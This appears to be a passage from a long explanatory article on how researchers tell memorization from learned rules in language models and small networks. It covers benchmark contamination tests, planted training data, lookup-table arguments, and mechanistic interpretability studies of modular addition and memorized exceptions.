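In another version of the test, the model has to fill in a hidden answer option from a multiple-choice question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. The researchers suspect that patterns in some of the new questions still helped the models guess.

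A model's output can also show that it has memorized a benchmark's hidden grading rules. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of models that work at a computer's command line, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A model might guess the vocal ranges, because choirs have customary ones. Guessing is a harder way to explain the result of an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, in which the model kept following a hidden rule after they had edited the task to contradict it.

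### Planting texts in the training data

Researchers can add known texts to a model's training data and hold back similar ones as controls, instead of inferring what the model trained on. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about them in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers kept those it couldn't answer without the documents. Because the events are fictional, a model can't have learned about them from other sources.

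The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two thirds of the events, mixed with 19 times as much ordinary web text. They then gave it multiple-choice questions about all the events:

| Questions about | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in training | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Held-out events | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

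Comparison with the held-out events shows that only about 0.5 of the 13.4 points are specific to the events in training. This difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the questions are treated as independent, so it is compatible with zero. Without the held-out events, the 13.4 points would have looked like memorized facts.

The model had mostly learned something that also helped with events it had never read about. The researchers could not identify it, but flaws in the questions may have contributed. Many wrong options were easy to rule out, such as "Western and Eastern" for a question about who discovered something. Learning what typical answers look like would help with such questions, even when the event was not in the training data.

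The same design gave a much clearer result for word-for-word memorization. Before training, the models could almost never reproduce the last 50 tokens of a document. With repeated training, they learned to complete the training documents but still almost never succeeded with held-out ones. However, memorizing the wording didn't guarantee that a model could use the facts. Models trained on short, structured fact sheets fitted the text almost perfectly but improved least on the questions.

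Developers can also plant benchmark questions to correct a contaminated score. Wei and colleagues tested this with the Hubble models, pairs of language models that differ only in whether test questions were added to their training data. Each added question appeared a randomly chosen number of times, between 1 and 256. The simplest detector used the model's loss on each question. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, its AUROC was 0.53 for questions added once, 0.72 for those added 16 times, and 1.00 for those added 64 or 256 times. Simple detectors needed only about ten planted questions to turn their scores into usable probabilities of contamination, but they could barely detect questions that had been added once.

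Dropping the contaminated questions isn't always enough. Suppose a model would get all of 50 easy questions right and 20% of 50 hard ones, for an accuracy of 60%. If it memorizes 30 of the hard questions, its accuracy rises to 84%. Dropping those 30 leaves 54 right answers out of 70, or 77%, because the remaining questions are easier than the full set. A correct estimate also has to include how the model would have done on the dropped questions. Wei and colleagues therefore average the following over all questions:

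P(contaminated) × P(right without contamination) + (1 − P(contaminated)) × observed result

The observed result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, if both probabilities are known exactly, the formula adds 30 × 0.2 = 6 to the 54 right answers and recovers the 60%. In practice, the second probability is the hard one to estimate. Wei and colleagues predict it with another language model that estimates how hard each question is, and this needs far more data than detecting contamination does. The method also needs the developer's cooperation, since outsiders can't add questions to a model's original training data.

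## What looking inside the network adds, and where it fails

A language model that fails an altered puzzle may have memorized the original or may rely on a brittle rule, and its answers don't show which. A researcher can often tell such explanations apart by changing one part of the network and seeing which answers change. But these internal tests can also fail, and at least one kind of failure makes a lookup table look like a network that can add.

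### What the answers leave open

A test covers only the inputs someone chose. For example, there are 16 million different questions that ask for the sum of two whole numbers from 1000 to 4999. If a network answers 10,000 randomly chosen ones correctly, we can be 95% confident that it gets no more than about 0.03% of all the questions wrong, but that still allows about 4,800 wrong sums. If it had memorized 2,000 wrong answers scattered among the 16 million, a random test of 10,000 would include 1.25 of them on average, and 29% of such tests would include none.

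Testing a system on every possible input would show what it does, but not how it does it. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine that converses by typing. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers records every such string that reads as a conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types sentence A, the machine picks at random a recorded string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

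Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of the player's own ability. Block argues that one particular way of producing replies rules out intelligence, however good the replies are, though he doesn't require an intelligent system to work the way people do. Saying that a network memorized its answers is the same kind of claim, because it is about where the answers came from.

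The argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle. In practice, the table quickly becomes too large to build as the conversation gets longer. If a person could choose among just 1,000 remarks at each turn, a ten-turn conversation would need more than 10^30 stored replies. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) considers how long such a machine could keep up a conversation under the laws of physics. The limit is a few seconds, according to *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post by the same author.

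That is a good argument for behavioural tests when there are vastly more possible questions than answers a system could store. But it rules out only a table of every answer, and a system could still combine rules with a great deal of memorized material. The argument also doesn't help with small tasks. A complete table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries of 6.8 bits each, or about 11 kilobytes, which would easily fit in the weights of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

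### Two ways to add perfectly

Real networks can also give the same answers by different methods. In the rotation method described earlier, which researchers call the clock, a network adds the angles of the two numbers on a circle. Other networks use a method called the pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two positions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare what the two methods compute, where *w* is the angle of one step:

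- Clock: (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)))
- Pizza: ½ (cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*), sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*))

The direction of the midpoint encodes half the sum, so doubling its angle gives the answer. For 100 and 50, the midpoint is at 238.95 degrees, and doubling that gives the same 477.9 degrees that the clock method gets by adding the two angles. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are on the circle, and here it is only 0.18 on a circle of radius 1. Unlike the clock method, this one has trouble with two numbers that are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. The network would need other circles for that pair.

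McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of a single algorithm, which resembles a classical way of finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the trained networks, each neuron's activity tends to follow a wave of one frequency. The neuron is active for a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and the right answer is where the groups for several frequencies overlap. They found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, both transformers and simpler designs.

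Whether a clock network and a pizza network use the same method therefore depends on how abstractly one describes them, and a claim about mechanism should specify the level of description. Either description is enough to distinguish them from memorization, because a lookup table doesn't need circular representations.

One network can contain both circuits at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats such parallel mechanisms as a reason to think that language models work very differently from people, even where the models have learned real principles. The network's output is the sum of what its mechanisms contribute, so one mechanism can hide another from anyone who sees only the output, as happened before grokking. Researchers can test each contribution separately by intervening on the network.

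### Wrong answers built on right ones

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, used interventions to find out how a network that has learned a rule also memorizes exceptions to it. A network that has memorized a false sum could output the same digits by retrieving the stored answer directly or by computing the true sum as usual and then overriding it.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. The first was to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999, written digit by digit. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5% had a wrong answer that differed from the true one in every digit, so a model could not get any of its digits by adding correctly. The 10,000 validation sums were all correct.

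The second task had questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text stated separately that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so a network could answer a new question by combining two facts. Drew, the person who connects the two facts, is the bridge entity. The task had 8,000 questions about invented people, 6,400 of them for training. In 5% of the training questions, the researchers replaced the answer with a random person.

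By the end of training, the networks reproduced nearly all the wrong training answers and also got nearly all the clean training and validation examples right. They learned the rule before they memorized the wrong answers. By step 4,000 on the addition task, the network gave the true answer to nearly 100% of the questions with wrong labels, although it had never seen those true answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers. In grokking, networks memorize first and learn the rule later, and Du and colleagues don't suggest that either order is universal.

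### What the inner layers still computed

Du and colleagues tested whether the trained network still computed the true sums by applying its readout to the activations of earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. They focused on the first digit of the answer, which largely determines the rest. When they supplied the correct first digit for a sum to which the network had memorized a wrong answer, it produced the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly.

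At the second-to-last layer, the logit lens gave the true first digit for about 50% of the memorized sums and the memorized wrong digit for about 10%. At the last layer, it gave the true digit for about 0% and the memorized one for about 100%. The last layer therefore replaced the correct digit with the memorized one in about half of the sums.

Always guessing the most common first digit would give about 22%, not 50%, so the layer clearly contains some information about the sum. But Du and colleagues point out that the leading digits of the two numbers are enough to get the answer's first digit right half the time. At that layer, the network may have added the leading digits without yet computing whether to carry a one.

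For the questions about people, the researchers fitted a linear probe to each layer. At layer 5, the probe recovered the true answer for more than 30% of the questions whose wrong answers the network had memorized, compared with 5% by chance. The test set had only about 64 questions, but the probe got at least 19 right, compared with about three expected by chance.

### Does memorization depend on the rule?

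The activations could contain a true answer that the network no longer uses. To test this, Du and colleagues removed the bridge entity from a layer's activations. They fitted a linear probe to identify the bridge, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe scored below 10%. They then put the altered activations back and ran the rest of the network.

A network could recall a false answer to a question about Adam's mentor without using Drew, by attaching the answer directly to the words of the question. Yet deleting bridge entities like Drew from the activations made the memorized answers much less likely, especially at layer 2. It had an even larger effect on correct answers to unseen questions. The two controls, deleting a random direction and deleting the average direction of the bridge entities, are somewhat weak because each removes a single direction, while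 a probe that tells 20 people apart can use many more. Some of the damage may therefore come from deleting more of the activations.

The researchers also tested whether memorization works like looking up an entry under a key. If it did, spoiling any part of the key should make the lookup fail. They interfered with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, by letting each token attend only to itself. To measure the effect of this and other interventions, they used a score called faithfulness:

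faithfulness = (logit after the intervention − logit in the corrupted run) / (logit in the normal run − logit in the corrupted run)

Each logit is for the answer the network normally gives, and the corrupted run uses activations from a different question. If that logit is 10 normally, 2 in the corrupted run and 8 after the intervention, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75.

In the task about people, blocking the important heads sharply reduced faithfulness for correct answers to new questions, but had a milder effect on memorized ones. In the addition task, blocking the heads that read the leading digits did the most damage to correct sums. Blocking the heads that read the second digits barely affected correct sums, but hurt the memorized answers about as much as blocking the others did. Du and colleagues conclude that information about the memorized answers is spread over several parts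 of the input and over intermediate results, so these answers don't depend on a single key.

Mapping the connections that mattered for each kind of answer gave a similar result. The connections used for correct answers were often a subset of those used for memorized ones. This overlap is weaker evidence in the case of addition, where the memorized answers needed such a large share of all the connections that almost any other set would overlap with them.

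### Small shifts in existing neurons

For addition, Du and colleagues traced the wrong answers to single neurons. They compared the finished network with a version from step 1,000, which still gave the true sums. One training example listed 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of 7564. In both versions, the neuron that mattered most for this error was strongly active for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. On this question, its activation fell from 2.07 in the earlier version to 0.18 in the finished network, although it still responded to most other sums in the same range much as before. The neuron otherwise served the general rule, with an exception for this one question. Du and colleagues call such exceptions outlier heuristics.

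They then replaced the activations of whole layers in the trained network with those from step 1,000, without changing the weights. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced the faithfulness of the memorized answers but hardly affected the correct ones. Substituting activations from a random question showed that the lower layers mattered less for both kinds of answer.

Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, had found largely separate neurons for the rule and the errors. The two results needn't conflict, because Doshi and colleagues corrupted seven times as large a share of the answers and used a network with a single hidden layer. A network with more errors to store may be more likely to use separate neurons for them. The arrangement matters to anyone who wants to delete the memorized answers without damaging the rule, but nobody can tell from the outputs which one a network has.

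The networks in *Reason to Rote* were small, and the researchers corrupted at most 10% of the answers. When they trained a larger model with half a billion weights from scratch on the addition task, the logit lens again showed true answers in the early layers and memorized ones later. They did not study models that had already learned to add from ordinary text.

### A filter that makes a table add

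The experiments above use several kinds of intervention to support their conclusions. A single internal test can be badly wrong, and addition modulo 113 is an exact example.

A broader version of the filter behind restricted loss can make a lookup table look as if it has learned to add. The filter keeps only the constant and the waves of every frequency in the logits that depend on *a* + *b*. Janati and colleagues applied it to a table that gives the right answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0 for each of the 3,830 training pairs, and gives every answer 0 for the held-out pairs. Before filtering, with ties going to the smallest number, the table got between 68 and 81 of the 8,939 held-out pairs right, depending on the split. After filtering, it got all of them right on all five splits.

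The reason is that the filter takes an average. Each wave has a frequency *k* for the first number and *l* for the second:

wave(*a*, *b*) = e^(2πi(*ka* + *lb*)/113)

Changing the pair to (*a* + *t*, *b* − *t*) leaves the sum the same and multiplies the wave by e^(2πi(*k* − *l*)*t*/113). If *k* and *l* are equal, this factor is always 1, so averaging over all 113 values of *t* leaves the wave unchanged. If they differ, the factors are evenly spaced around a circle and average to zero, so the wave disappears. The waves that remain are the constant and those that depend only on *a* + *b*, which are the ones the filter keeps. Filtering is therefore the same as replacing the logits for each pair with their average over the 113 pairs with the same sum.

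For example, 113 pairs have the sum 37. About 34 of them are in the training set, where the table gives 37 a logit of 1. After averaging, each of the 113 pairs gives 37 a logit of about 34/113 and all other answers 0. The filter has copied the training answers to the held-out pairs. The copying fails only if some sum has no training pair, which has a probability below 3 in 10^16.

The problem also affects real networks. In one run, Janati and colleagues found that the filtered logits were right for 95.14% of all pairs at step 3,000, when the network's held-out accuracy was 0.30%. A table does even better on the same test, so the 95.14% can't show that the network had a nearly complete hidden rule, or even that it had begun to learn one.

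### What happens to the size of the logits

The filter also makes the table's logits much smaller, which affects the loss but not the accuracy. The following calculation is the author's own check, not a published result.

The training set has 3,830/113, or about 33.9, pairs for each sum. Averaging therefore shrinks the table's correct logit from 1 to 33.9/113, or 0.30. Keeping only five frequencies, the number Nanda and colleagues' main network used, shrinks it further. The averaged logit for an answer is a single spike at the right sum. When the spike is written as waves, the constant contributes 1/113 of its height and each of the 56 frequencies contributes 2/113. The constant and five frequencies contribute 11/113, so the correct logit becomes 0.30 × 11/113, or about 0.03.

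A trained network has larger logits, so suppose the table uses 20 instead of 1, which makes it about as confident on its training pairs as the network of Nanda and colleagues:

| Version of the table | Correct logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, training pairs | 20 | 0.0000002 |
| Unfiltered, held-out pairs | 0 | 4.73 |
| All addition waves, any pair | 6.0 | 0.25 |
| Five frequencies, any pair | 0.58 | About 4.2 |

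With five frequencies, the table's loss is little better than that of an even spread of probability over the answers. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss. A measure based on loss, such as restricted loss, is therefore less likely to mislead than one based on accuracy.

The filtered loss can still be misleading. Janati and colleagues built a second table that replaces each 1 with a value of about 3.3, which is 113 divided by the number of training pairs with the same sum. Averaging brings the correct logit back to exactly 1, and any single frequency with the constant is enough to get every pair right. Because every answer is right, making the table's logits large enough would bring the filtered loss arbitrarily close to zero.

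Comparing the correct logit before and after filtering on the training pairs avoids this problem. When the filter keeps all the addition waves, the ratio of the filtered logit to the original is about 0.30 for both tables, however large the logits are. The ratio is 1 for a network that gives identical logits to all pairs with the same sum.

In one of two further checks, Janati and colleagues average only over other held-out pairs with the same sum, so that no training answer can enter the average and the lookup table contributes nothing. In five networks that had learned to add, measured just before their accuracy collapsed, this average gave the right answer for at least 98.18% of held-out pairs. The calculation depends on knowing which pairs have the same sum, but the result shows that the networks' logits for unseen pairs contained information about the sum.

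The other check is to remove the addition waves and keep the rest. This lowers the table's correct logit by about 0.30, from 1 to 0.70 on training pairs and from 0 to −0.30 on held-out ones. The table still answers every training pair correctly and gets every held-out pair wrong, for an accuracy of 30% over all pairs. Networks that had learned to add fell to an accuracy of about 1.5% or less on average, so their answers on training pairs, as well as held-out ones, depended on the addition waves.

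### Why lookup is hard to demonstrate

All these checks work because researchers know what rule to look for. They can write it down, find the parts of the network that carry it out, and show that the network gives wrong answers when those parts are removed. Pure lookup leaves much less direct evidence. Usually the evidence is only that researchers searched for a general mechanism and didn't find one, and they may have missed it because they looked at the wrong representation of the network. For example, the waves in a network that does modular addition are hard to see in the raw weights but obvious after a Fourier transform.

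A Google DeepMind team tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used ablation to narrow the lookup down to five layers with about 50,000 neurons. These layers reliably produced the sport from the tokens of an athlete's name, but the team could not explain how.

The researchers think the failure was to be expected. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into steps with meaningful results, such as the position of a sum on a circle. Pure memorization has no relevant general features for those results to represent, so they can only be arbitrary mixtures of facts about individual athletes, and the only complete explanation is the list of athletes and their sports. Where a task also has rules of thumb, researchers can hope to explain that part, but they would still have to list the exceptions.

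The computation might still be organized across the neurons in some way. For instance, each neuron could be a weak predictor of the answer, with the network adding up thousands of independent predictions. The team found it hard to make progress by testing such hypotheses, because each one they refuted had close variants that were harder to test. They suggest asking instead which training examples led to an answer, which addresses why the network gives that answer rather than how.

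A literal lookup table built from logic gates compares the input with each stored example, so it contains signals that come on for one training example and no other. Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2019), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, looked for such signals in networks trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. They translated each network into logic gates and ran the training images through it. Whenever a signal took a value that it had on only a few training images, they flipped it. If the network relied on recognizing individual images, these flips should ruin its answers.

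Flipping values that occurred on at most 64 images lowered training accuracy by about 45% in a network with random labels, 20% in one trained for 100 epochs on true labels, and 1.4% in one trained for only two epochs. So the test correctly ranked the networks by how much they overfitted, without a held-out set. But the random-label network didn't look much like a lookup table, which would have a signal with a unique value for every training image. The network had no such signal for 54,094 of them. The results also depended on how the researchers translated the network into gates, and they warn that the method is unsuitable if someone may have built the network to deceive.

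In very small networks, memorization can produce a recognizable geometric pattern. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained networks to compress inputs with 10,000 features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When there were few training examples, the weights for the features looked disorderly, but the two-number codes for the examples were evenly spaced around a circle. When there were many examples, the network arranged five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these extremes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern. Henighan and colleagues suggest that memorizing networks represent single training examples as features, but they call this a naive theory that is probably too simple for real models.

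### Building a memorizer by hand

Another way to test how well people understand lookup is to have them build it. In July 2026, researchers published a challenge to write down the weights of a network that memorizes arbitrary facts, without training it by the usual methods. Each fact links a pair of input symbols to a label chosen at random, so there is no rule to discover. The network has a single hidden layer, with fewer neurons than there are different symbols.

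Their own solution assigns a set of neurons to each label and chooses the weights so that these neurons are all inactive for facts with that label. For a wrong label, at least one of its neurons is usually active and lowers that label's logit. The number of facts the network could store with 90% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to its number of weights, as it does in trained networks, but trained networks of the same size stored about 9.7 times as many facts. The gap fell to a factor of about 3.5 when the researchers built only the first layer by hand and trained the last one.

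The trained networks also seemed to work differently, using patterns of active neurons rather than silent ones. If the hidden layer is slightly larger than the set of symbols, a much simpler construction can store every possible fact, but the researchers doubt that training would find it. So even when the task is pure memorization and every training example is known, people can't yet write down a mechanism that matches what training produces.

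The most direct evidence that a network has memorized something often comes from its answers. If it reproduces a random number planted in its training data, or a wrong sum that no rule would give, it must have stored information about that example. Looking inside the network can then show whether the memorized answer has its own neurons or depends on the general rule. In the networks Du and colleagues studied, it depended on the general rule.

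### When behaviour is enough, and what internal checks cost

Sometimes it doesn't matter how a network gets its answers. If it only has to read postcodes from one kind of scanner, and the scanner and handwriting won't change, a large sample of new images is enough to estimate its error rate, and explaining the mechanism would not improve the estimate. For modular addition, someone who only needs right answers can check all 12,769 input pairs. Looking inside is worthwhile when the network will face new kinds of input, when nobody knows what was in its training data, or when someone wants to remove what it has memorized.

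The computation required rises quickly with the size of the network. To measure how much one component matters, a researcher typically runs the network normally, runs it on a different question, and then repeats the normal run with that component's activations replaced. The researcher has to repeat the last step for every component. Testing the 50,000 neurons in the sport-recall layers of Pythia takes 50,000 of these runs for each pair of questions, and testing every pair of neurons would take 1.25 billion.

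Du and colleagues mapped connections using a shortcut that estimates each connection's individual effect from two runs and one gradient calculation, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes. The shortcut assumes that larger changes have proportionally larger effects. When they don't, the estimate can be wrong, so the connections it identifies still need testing by direct replacement.

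Chatterjee and Mishchenko's method would be even harder to scale up. It turned networks with 335,114 parameters into circuits of 35 to 52 million gates, or more than 100 gates per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would need over 100 billion gates.

Researchers studying large language models often begin with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into features people may be able to interpret. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it activated most strongly only for that bridge. Artificially increasing it made the model mention the bridge when answering unrelated questions, so the feature affected the output as well as reflecting the input.

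A feature like this shows that a model connects many descriptions of the same thing. It doesn't show whether the model memorized a particular answer about the bridge or worked it out from other facts. Finding that out would require tracing how the model produced that answer. Beckmann and Queloz also report continuing doubts about the autoencoders, because some of the features may be statistical artefacts and others may stop working on inputs unlike those used to find them.
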